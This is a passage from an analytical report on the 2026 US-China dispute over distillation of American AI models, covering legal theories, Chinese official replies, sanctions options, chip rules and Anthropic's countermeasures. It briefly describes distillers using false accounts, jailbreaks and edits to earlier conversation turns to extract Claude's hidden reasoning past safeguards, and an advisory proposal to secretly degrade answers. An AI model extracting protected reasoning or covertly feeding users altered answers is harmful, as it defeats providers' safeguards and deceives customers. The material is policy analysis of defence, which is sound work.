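Just Security's main reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions. This distinguishes them from a developer who collects pages that anyone can read, but less clearly from one who downloads millions of pirated books. American laboratories have also been accused of breaking terms and evading controls. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had kept collecting posts against the site's rules after claiming to have stopped, which Anthropic disputes. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, accusing it of circumventing technological protections. These allegations aren't proof,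 but Just Security's reply assumes a cleaner record than American laboratories may have.

Just Security also argues that courts can hold American laboratories to account. This is a better answer, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment supports it. An American author can sue Anthropic and collect, while Anthropic would struggle to do the same to Moonshot. That difference explains why the government might step in for the laboratories and leave authors to the courts, but it doesn't show that Moonshot did anything worse.

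The last reply is that Washington has a national-security interest in keeping American capabilities away from the Chinese military, whatever American companies have done. That interest could justify a government response, but it has nothing to do with ownership, since it would exist even if Anthropic had given its answers away for free.

The consistency objection therefore counts against the claim that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself. It doesn't excuse using false accounts, since a company that took books unlawfully can still be a victim of fraud.

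### Four ways to get the same training data

*The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how the developer gained access to the teacher model and on the contracts and statutes governing that access. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to improve a programming model and has four ways to do it.

| What the laboratory does | Clearest wrong | What an accuser would struggle to prove | Status of "theft" |
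|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an account in its own name, pays, and trains a competitor against the terms | Breach of contract | The size of the loss | Rhetoric |
| Does the same through false identities | Breach of contract, and possibly unauthorised access or fraud | That a false name made the access unauthorised, or that the answers are property | Analogy, unless it obtains real secrets |
| Breaks in and copies the model's parameters | Trade-secret theft and computer crime | Who did it | Law |
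| Trains on Claude's answers that other people have posted online | Usually none against Anthropic | That the laboratory owed Anthropic any duty | Rhetoric |

A student model could be equally good whether the laboratory got its training answers through an honest account or a false one, because the text is the same. Lying to get the answers may therefore be a crime without making them anyone's property. In everyday morality, obtaining a service by deception is close enough to theft that the analogy isn't silly. Distillation could literally be theft if the laboratory used deceptive prompts to extract the model's real hidden reasoning and a court accepted that reasoning as a trade secret.

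Copying a model's parameters is fundamentally different from distillation. A laboratory that copied Anthropic's parameters would have the model itself, including any abilities the laboratory had never thought to ask about, and would have taken something Anthropic kept secret. Nobody in the public dispute over distillation has accused a Chinese company of doing this.

If a laboratory trains on answers from Anthropic's models that users posted online, Anthropic would have little legal basis for complaint. A user who shared the answers for training might have broken Anthropic's terms, but the laboratory never agreed to those terms. Anyone whose own writing appears in the posts may have a copyright claim.

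Public accusations have rarely distinguished these cases. The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) applied the word "theft" to the whole September advisory, although the advisory's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an openly licensed model that may have been distilled without any wrongdoing.

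## China's answer

Chinese officials rejected the memo within a day. The embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander" and said that "China attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about the accusations at the foreign ministry's regular briefing in Beijing on 24 April, spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". He also urged Washington to "stop its containment on China's sci-tech development" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*, 2026).

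Neither Guo nor the embassy discussed proxy accounts, jailbreaks or any particular company. They had little to rebut in April, because Kratsios had named no company and attached no evidence. The embassy's remark about intellectual property describes government policy and does not address what MiniMax or Moonshot did with Claude.

### "Technological coercion"

State media made Guo's reply sound harsher in English. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported that Guo had told the US to stop "technological coercion against China", and Zhou (2026) used the same phrase in China Daily's *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*. The foreign ministry's own English text uses "containment" instead. In the bilingual *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026), Guo's Chinese word is 遏压, which combines "contain" and "suppress". Coercion means forcing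 a country to do something, whereas Guo was complaining that Washington wants to hold China back.

That complaint about motive has some support. Anthropic used its February accusations to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, which would also hurt its Chinese competitors. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Bessent was using the accusation to reassure Americans about their lead, much as Chinese critics say Washington does, but having something to gain from an accusation does not make it false.

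Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a milder version of the argument. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) wrote that the belief in Washington that China's rise in AI is a security problem was shaping American policy, "whether fully substantiated or not". She worried that barriers put up in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide, a concern that would apply even if the accusations were true.

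### The Fudan analysis

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published on 20 May, gives the fullest Chinese argument. It begins by arguing that distillation is ordinary. It notes that Anthropic itself called the practice "widely used and legitimate", and that two well-known American university projects, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models. The paper says Americans call the same practice theft when Chinese companies do it.

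They then explain why American companies would object now. A single training run for a frontier model can cost billions of dollars. If a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply through distillation, the company that paid for the training earns a smaller return, so it asks the government for protection. They think the government helps by keeping the meaning of "distillation" vague.

Finally, the analysts argue that distillation can't account for China's progress. A student model can approach its teacher on particular tasks, but it can't learn an efficient architecture from the teacher's answers. They credit Chinese developers with such architectural advances, including DeepSeek's methods for reducing the computation that attention requires on long texts. As evidence of demand, they count more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama.

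The point about architecture is good, and DeepSeek V4's efficiency supports it. Qwen's popularity is less relevant, because developers choose a model for its quality and price, whatever its makers trained it on.

The second and third steps are also in tension. The explanation of American anxiety requires distillation to be powerful enough to ruin the return on a huge investment, but the defence of Chinese laboratories' reputation requires it to contribute little. The analysts could reply that American companies overestimate the threat, or that distillation saves a competitor money without giving it new ideas. Neither reply fits easily with their forecast that American measures could cause a sudden rise in late-stage training costs and "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". Blocking access to American models would cause such a gap only if developers had been getting a lot of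 data from them.

The analysts mention Anthropic's claim that the laboratories used a "massive number of fraudulent accounts", but never answer it. They also write that Washington and the industry have agreed to define distillation as theft, even though they acknowledge earlier that Kratsios accepts some distillation as legitimate.

### Defending the technique

China's commerce ministry gave the same defence after the September advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), its spokesperson called distillation a "neutral technical method" that model developers everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed "their extensive distillation of Chinese models".

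This is more a claim that the facts don't matter than a denial of them. It would be a strong answer to anyone who wanted to ban distillation, but the memo calls the technique vital. American officials also told reporters in July that they distinguish legitimate distillation from large-scale extraction, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The comparison with American developers has a similar weakness. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models for others to build on, so an American lab doesn't need a false name to train on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all.

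A law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology made a legal defence in People's Daily Online on 12 September. *中国AI企业之“罪”，不在蒸馏，而在进步* (2026), whose title means that the "crime" of China's AI companies is progress, not distillation, argues that legality depends on how people use a technology, not on the technology itself. The professor cites the American rule that protects products with substantial lawful uses. But the principle helps the accusers, because false accounts and jailbreaks, which he doesn't mention, are ways of using a technology. He also argues that no international rules yet settle whether developers may train on a model's outputs, so one country shouldn't impose its own answer. The law is indeed unsettled, even in the United States.

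The professor adds that distillation is customary and that Chinese companies that follow the custom act reasonably and lawfully. This strongly suggests he accepts that they distil, though he doesn't say whose models they use. Three days earlier, the commerce ministry had said the accusations had no factual basis.

### The closest thing to an answer about the accounts

Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied to the advisory on 9 September without addressing its contents. She said that China's AI "comes from greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology", and asked Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, repeated Guo's line from April almost exactly, calling the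 American "hyping" of distillation a "deliberate attack on China's development" in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, pointed out that Mao did not dispute any of the allegations against individual companies, the account of how they routed their requests, or the claim that teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The excuse for not addressing specifics in April no longer applied by September, because the American agencies had named six companies and dozens of models. Beijing also doesn't seem to have mentioned the advisory's errors about release dates, which would have been easy to attack.

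In its statement of the same day, the commerce ministry came closer to addressing the charge about false accounts. It complained that some American AI companies abuse their market position by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, "such as broad geographic restrictions", and suspected that Washington wanted to officially support those terms. This implies that Chinese users did nothing very wrong if the rule they broke was itself abusive. English-speaking readers could easily have missed this argument, because Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) omitted the passage.

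This argument is more serious than the appeal to common practice, but it has two problems. First, China itself blocks American models, so Beijing has weak grounds to object when American companies refuse Chinese customers. Second, if Anthropic lifted its geographic restriction, a laboratory in Hangzhou could open an account in its own name but would still not be allowed to distil Claude, because Anthropic forbids its customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. The ministry also said that AI resources "should be openly and fairly accessible" to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the embassy's respect for intellectual property if those resources include a company's closed model.

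### The complaint about proof

Chinese officials have said throughout that the accusations lack a factual basis. Evidence almost certainly exists, given the account records that Anthropic describes, but the officials would be right to say that the public can't check it, because neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published such records.

Chinese officials could have pressed this point harder. In their statements, Guo, Mao and the commerce ministry neither asked Washington to produce its records nor offered to examine them. The companies could also release their own evidence, such as where they got the data for the later stages of training, but none has.

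China's Ministry of Commerce offered a factual argument in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Its *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, released on 27 July, said that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones and that some already lead in certain skills. This implies that a copier would need more time. The argument has some force for K3, which Moonshot released only 37 days after Fable 5 reached the public. It works less well for older accusations, since GPT-4o, for example, had been available for more than a year before Moonshot released Kimi K2. Two models released in the same month can also differ a good deal in ability.

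CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the July statement oddly rejects the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, just as a defendant can deny an act and add that it would have been legal. But the ministry's wording is weaker than a flat denial, because it says that Washington's "labels" and threats lack a factual basis and never states that Moonshot did not train on Claude's answers.

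### What the companies said

Moonshot is the only one of the six companies known to have answered the 2026 accusations directly. According to DW (2026), it told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improved performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. This denial concerns the cause of K3's performance, so Moonshot could still have trained on Fable 5's answers and gained only a little from them.

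Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed the American campaign in May in *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026). In August, it expanded on Moonshot's defence in *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), arguing that K3's performance "simply cannot be achieved through distillation alone". The newspaper listed new attention methods that Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, and quoted Nathan Lambert's praise for Chinese laboratories' skill at building models.

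Lambert is a fair source to cite, but he had also estimated in February that data from Claude could meaningfully improve Moonshot's later training. In the post that am730 (2026) reproduced, Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", not that distillation explained everything.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory, according to The Next Web. A company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing, particularly when its accuser has records that could contradict a careless denial, so the companies' silence does not amount to a confession.

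### Chinese voices that concede the point

Some people in China's AI industry have been franker than its diplomats. The Fudan researcher Wang Xiang's call to end "reliance on shortcuts" is an ambiguous example. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder told the company's Seed research team in July that it would not rely on distillation to improve its models. Zhang would have little reason to rule this out if nobody in the industry did it. But ByteDance isn't among the six companies, and he may have wanted to keep it off the list.

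Interconnected described a Chinese team that tried to buy training data from domestic suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor and unreliable. It concluded that laboratories in this position turn to distillation because they have no alternative. This account is more sympathetic than Washington's and more believable than Beijing's official claims of self-reliance.

Reuters' November review of Chinese documents is harder for Beijing to dismiss. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were training their systems on American models' responses and that the practice had reached industrial scale. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site, cited lower costs and the shortage of advanced chips as their reasons. If the review is right, Mao was wrong to call the distillation claims "false allegations", though the claims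 about the accounts could still be false.

### Warnings and countermeasures

Beijing's tone hardened when Washington began to talk about penalties. On 22 July, Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses to distillation. Liu, at the embassy, first called Kratsios's claims about Moonshot "entirely unfounded", as TVB News' *Top US tech official says China Moonshot AI stole from US Fable* (2026) reported. Then, on 27 July, the commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and warned that China would "take all necessary measures" against any action causing "substantive harm" to its interests.

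The phrase is less specific than it sounds, since the ministry used it again the same day in a separate statement about a 12.5% American tariff, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In September the ministry went a little further, saying China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the US moved to suppress Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation. That warning made the headline of Chen and Li's Global Times article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry offered talks alongside the warning, and it did not say in either statement what the measures would be.

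As of early December, China doesn't appear to have announced any countermeasure over distillation. In June it put 10 American entities on its Export Restricted Namelist and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. But the Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference June 25, 2026* (2026) explains these steps as a reply to Washington's list of "Chinese military companies", a separate dispute.

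China's only reported investigation was of its own companies. After Anthropic alleged in September that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending sensitive user data to Claude, The Information reported that China was looking into possible leaks by both. The investigation does not prove that either company used Claude, but it suggests that Chinese officials had not ruled it out.

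## What the US government promised and what it did

China hasn't had to carry out its threatened countermeasures, because Washington hasn't penalised any company for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, and the government doesn't appear to have added any since. Besides penalties, Kratsios promised in April that the administration would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices.

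### Sharing information

Trump strengthened the first promise on 5 June, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He used it mainly to speed up the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported, but one paragraph is about protecting American models. In it, Trump gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks".

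This was firmer than anything in Kratsios's memo because it came from the president, named the responsible officials and set a deadline of 3 October. But Trump wrote only that the partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing AI systems by attacking them, helping to vet staff and improving security at data centres. The agencies don't appear to have announced a partnership on distillation. That is only weak evidence that they missed the deadline, because intelligence agencies often keep such work private.

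The clearest case of sharing is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, 138 days after the memo. It fits Kratsios's promise well, because the agencies named six companies and described how those companies got access. They also marked the document as free for anyone to share.

Anthropic probably learned little about its own attackers from the advisory, since its February post had already included some of the best details. A smaller developer or cloud company without its own investigators may have learned more. In June, CNAS had written that even the largest companies lack the real affiliations of the people behind anonymous accounts and a map of the businesses and servers that transfer stations depend on. It suggested that the NSA supply this information through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already shares mostly unclassified intelligence with defence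 contractors, and that the government sponsor security clearances for a few people at each large AI company.

Officials would have good reason to share that kind of information privately, because if they published a list of a transfer station's servers, the operator would know which ones to replace. It is therefore hard to tell from the public record how much the companies have received. ASIS International asked the White House in April for details of its work with the companies but got no reply.

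### Helping competitors compare notes

Distillers spread their requests over several companies, so those companies have to compare records to see a whole campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already belong to an industry body where they can do this, the Frontier Model Forum, which works on AI safety and security. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. In June, xAI wasn't a member, and CNAS wanted the forum to also admit aggregators such as OpenRouter to share information about distillation.

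American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic told OpenAI which stolen payment cards had turned up in a distillation campaign, that would look like ordinary security work, but if the two agreed to refuse the same customers, a rejected customer could call it a boycott. Just Security said narrow sharing of security information would probably survive in court, where judges would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But they would decide case by case, so a cautious company lawyer would prefer to let another company test the law first.

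The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits when a provider can disclose its customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property". CNAS wrote that nobody has settled how this applies to sharing across a whole industry. The Act generally lets a provider give records such as payment details to another private company, though contracts and other privacy laws may not. The rules are stricter for giving records to the government and for sharing the content of messages. That content probably includes prompts, which are the best evidence that somebody is distilling a model.

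CNAS proposed a way for companies to compare suspicious prompts without showing them to anyone. Each company would convert its suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes that are calculated from a text and can't easily be turned back into it, and put them in a shared database. If Google and Anthropic submitted the same hash, they would know that both had received the same prompt. Technology companies already use a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos. Distillers would be harder to catch this way, because distillation campaigns use thousands of variations on a template, and changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash. The companies would need hashes that stay similar when the text does, but these may also reveal more about the text.

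The government has solved a similar problem before. In 2014, companies were reluctant to tell each other about hackers for the same antitrust reasons, so the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns". They reasoned that the information was technical and limited and didn't include prices or other commercial secrets. The following year, Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. CNAS explained that distillation doesn't fit neatly into that exemption because a distiller abuses a commercial service and doesn't need malware or a break-in.

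Soon after the memo, the Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, asked the Justice Department and the FTC for an equivalent statement on distillation. CNAS made a similar request in June that also covered the Stored Communications Act. Neither agency appears to have issued a statement by early December. Just Security had suggested that Congress could also add protection when it renewed the 2015 Act, which was due to expire on 30 September.

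In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advised AI companies to share intelligence with one another. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, but another branch of the department apparently hadn't said that such sharing was lawful. A company could cite the advisory as evidence that its motives were good. But the FBI doesn't decide antitrust cases, and its advice wouldn't prevent a customer from suing.

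### The three recommendations

The advisory is also the government's main contribution on best practices. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions. The first was to detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, for example by comparing an account's usage with its subscription, or by looking for new accounts that use their full allowance at once or handle as much traffic as a large business. The second was to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. The third was to match up activity across model developers, cloud companies and aggregators.

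The first and third are sensible, but the companies already knew about them, and Anthropic had described similar detection methods in February. The second is more unusual, and it could give Kratsios's April warning about "fragile foundations" some basis. If Anthropic put small errors into the answers it gave a suspected distiller, the student model would learn those errors, and its developer might not find out until after training.

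Giving suspected distillers worse answers can also harm ordinary customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and about 1,000 ordinary customers, so more than half of those getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong. The provider could require stronger evidence before altering answers, but it would then miss more distillers.

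A customer whose request is blocked by mistake knows it and can complain, but one who gets a subtly altered answer may put faulty code into a product or rely on a wrong figure without learning that the answer was altered. The agencies say the Chinese companies check for worsened answers. Honest customers have no system for doing this, so altered answers could fool them more reliably than they fool distillers. If a Chinese developer trained an open-weight model on altered answers and published it, the American companies that build on such models would also inherit the errors.

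A provider can make its answers less valuable without making them wrong, for example by shortening an explanation or withholding the reasoning behind it. Honest customers would still get correct results. The agencies' phrase is broad enough to include this approach, which would be a much safer way to follow their advice than giving wrong answers.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic has mainly taken that safer approach. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. According to a Chinese summary, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), the company concentrated on the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which distillers value more than the answer itself.

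Anthropic had measured the value of that reasoning by training one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the second scored 71.8%. The model trained on summaries still did fairly well, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation less useful but doesn't prevent it. The comparison doesn't show how much distillation improves a model that has never been trained on Claude's output.

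Anthropic's new defences have three parts. It restricted how new API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, because distillers had used such edits to draw out hidden reasoning. It also stopped its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Second, it added classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning and, by its own count, wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Third, it made repeated attempts harder and more expensive by lowering the limits on suspicious accounts and, since 24 September, charging for requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic said it had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

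Anthropic acknowledged that these measures have drawbacks. Some developers had to rewrite their software, and an honest customer whose request triggers a classifier now pays for an answer they never receive. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which came to trillions of tokens. That figure is hard to reconcile with the September advisory, in which the agencies counted "billions of tokens" extracted from all American companies since late 2024. Anthropic may have counted both the text distillers sent and Claude's replies, or the traffic may have grown enormously. The public still has no consistent measure of how much distillation takes place.

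The headline figure, a 10- to 100-fold drop quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), also covers only "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". A distiller could still collect final answers or have Claude grade another model's work. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a method that fooled the classifiers would be missing from both the count of attacks and the total extracted. Still, people close to Z.AI and Moonshot partly blamed American safeguards for slowing the companies' work, which is independent evidence that the defences have had some effect.

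Anthropic urged other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures, because distillers will otherwise move to whichever model is easiest to copy. Moonshot had reportedly begun to do so by November, turning to Google's and Meta's models. One company's success against distillers therefore makes Kratsios's promise of coordination more important. Zhou reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, drew nearly the opposite lesson, suggesting that company defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene over open models.

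### How the Entity List and sanctions work

Kratsios's last promise was to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. The two most likely measures, a listing by the Commerce Department and sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), would affect a laboratory very differently.

When a supplier applies for a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a company on the Entity List, officials often start by assuming they will refuse. Americans can still pay the company, buy from it and sell it many services, including API access. Commerce's export rules don't currently cover API access, so Anthropic could legally let a listed company query its models. CNAS concluded that a listing would mainly damage the company's reputation and force American companies to screen their customers more carefully.

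Z.AI's history supports that view. Commerce put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to distillation. If the September advisory is right, the listing didn't stop it from distilling the latest American models in 2026. A listing would also do little to tighten the other five companies' supply of advanced chips. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs Commerce's export controls, reminded exporters that they already need a licence to supply such chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use abroad.

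IEEPA is more powerful. Once a president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the government can freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with the company. CNAS distinguished two ways to use IEEPA against distillers, and IAPS suggested another law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

| Measure | Effect on the laboratory | Would Anthropic have to refuse its API requests? |
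|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send it controlled American goods, software or technology | Not under Commerce's current reading |
| IEEPA ban on services | American cloud and AI companies can't serve it, but other trade continues | Yes |
| IEEPA blocking sanctions | Americans must freeze its property and stop almost all dealings with it and with firms it owns half or more of | Yes |
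| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The president picks penalties from a list, for significant theft of trade secrets | Depends on the penalties |

Anthropic already refuses Chinese-owned customers, so a ban on services would require only what it is already trying to do. DeepSeek could still hide its identity by using a transfer station. The ban would matter more to cloud companies and aggregators, which have weaker reasons to look for distillers. The Treasury can fine a company for breaking sanctions even if it didn't know whom it was serving, and that risk would give Amazon or OpenRouter a financial reason to find out.

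### Threats and proposals

The administration made its most specific threat in July, when Bessent warned that distillation amounting to IP theft could lead to sanctions or placement on the Entity List. But he didn't say what would count as IP theft or give Moonshot, which Kratsios accused the same day, a deadline to stop. By early December, the administration had imposed neither penalty and had reportedly shelved a plan to add DeepSeek to the list.

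Policy groups had offered the government more detailed plans. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute proposed escalating in stages. Commerce would first put the responsible laboratories on the Entity List. The president would then create a sanctions programme under IEEPA, starting with intermediate penalties and moving to full blocking sanctions if the penalties failed. The government could later extend the sanctions to the proxy operators and others who had helped.

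CNAS borrowed the idea of stages but started with the resellers. It would impose blocking sanctions on transfer station operators immediately, but at first would only bar American companies from serving the Chinese developers. If the developers kept distilling, they would face blocking sanctions too. The State Department would tell Beijing and the companies in advance which conduct would trigger each step. CNAS also wanted the Treasury to warn banks about transfer stations, and the Justice Department to ask for help from places where many of them operate, such as Hong Kong and Singapore.

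CNAS's order seems better suited to the problem, because a ban on services covers API access and the Entity List doesn't. Its weakness is that resellers are easy to replace. CNAS recognised that sanctioned operators would reopen under new names, and suggested that American companies check any new reseller for the same servers, staff and payment channels.

IAPS focused more on chips. It argued in May that a laboratory needs computing power to use the answers it collects, so Commerce should consider distillation when it decides on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and should also look at Chinese companies' rented access to chips abroad. For penalties, it recommended considering the Entity List and the 2022 intellectual property law. That law applies only to trade secrets, and a model's ordinary answers probably don't contain any. IAPS seems to have recognized this problem, because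 it asked Congress to declare that companies found to have carried out extraction attacks are "deemed" to have engaged in significant trade-secret theft.

### Costs and doubts

American cloud companies would bear much of the burden of any penalty. Just Security, which favours penalties, accepted that a listing would impose "meaningful screening and diligence burdens" on cloud providers, aggregators and platforms that do business with the listed laboratories. Blocking sanctions would go further and disrupt payments, hosting and licensing. Amazon, for example, would have to work out whether it could keep offering the laboratories' models alongside Claude.

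It would be harder to determine how sanctions apply to companies that merely downloaded a Chinese open-weight model. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, the maker of Cursor might still run a product based on Moonshot's model, even though it had no contract with Moonshot and owed it nothing. Just Security recommended that the government give companies time to adjust and issue general licences, which permit whole categories of dealings that sanctions would otherwise forbid. But the sanctions would hurt Moonshot less if the government permitted more of these dealings.

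Sceptics doubt that any of this will deter China. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Lawfare observed that a dispute over chips could upset the summit, and that China had already spent 20 years taking intellectual property from advanced economies. A laboratory that saw Washington's priorities the same way would expect threats to fade whenever Trump wanted something from Xi. Penalties on particular companies would also miss some of the laboratories that benefit. Just Security cites a Taiwanese think tank's finding that other Chinese laboratories use published methods and open-weight models to acquire abilities already extracted from American models, without contacting an American provider themselves.

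Some evidence suggests that the threats haven't worked so far. Seven months after the memo, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) found Chinese organisations using "increasingly sophisticated ways" to train on the output of American models. The finding is suggestive at best, because it relies on patents and academic papers, which often describe work done long before they appear. It also reflects only the effect of threats, since the government hasn't yet used any legal powers against distillation. Just Security argues that such powers won't deter anyone "until deployed or credibly threatened".

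### The November rule on chips abroad

Washington's strongest action against these companies in 2026 concerned chips in data centres abroad, not distillation. Commerce issued the 132-page rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) noted that Commerce skipped the usual public comment period beforehand, as agencies often do in emergencies.

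The rule closes a gap in the older controls, which kept Chinese companies from freely buying Nvidia's best chips but let them rent the chips in Malaysia over the internet. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that provides a significant amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commerce will decide each application separately. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

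Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Leading developers train on many thousands of chips, so the rule would cover any cluster big enough for a model like Kimi K3. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips among linked data centres, because it counts those together.

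Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer is an American company. Commerce sees a higher risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted. The effects seem to have reached the market quickly. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour.

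Commerce didn't present any of this as a response to distillation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The bureau called the change "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Those controls date back to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

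The rule had other immediate causes. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that a bill to control remote access to chips had already passed the House, and that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of a company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it, which suggests a link to Bessent's threat. But the Treasury could have wanted tighter chip controls even if no one had distilled Claude.

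The rule also meets a request IAPS made because of distillation. It will make copied answers harder to use, since a laboratory needs chips to train on them. But it could also increase demand for those answers, since distillation is partly a way to make up for a shortage of chips.

The rule is poorly targeted as a punishment for distillation because it applies to every Chinese company above the threshold, whether or not the company distills. ByteDance, whose founder has said its research team won't rely on distillation, faces the same limits as Moonshot. A company that stopped distilling would gain nothing under the rule, so the rule does little to discourage distillation.

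### Promises kept and not kept

| What Kratsios promised | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share information with AI companies | The September advisory named six companies and described their methods. How much the government shared privately is unknown. | Kept |
| Help companies coordinate | Three agencies urged companies to share intelligence, but the government doesn't appear to have removed the legal doubts that hold them back. | Not kept |
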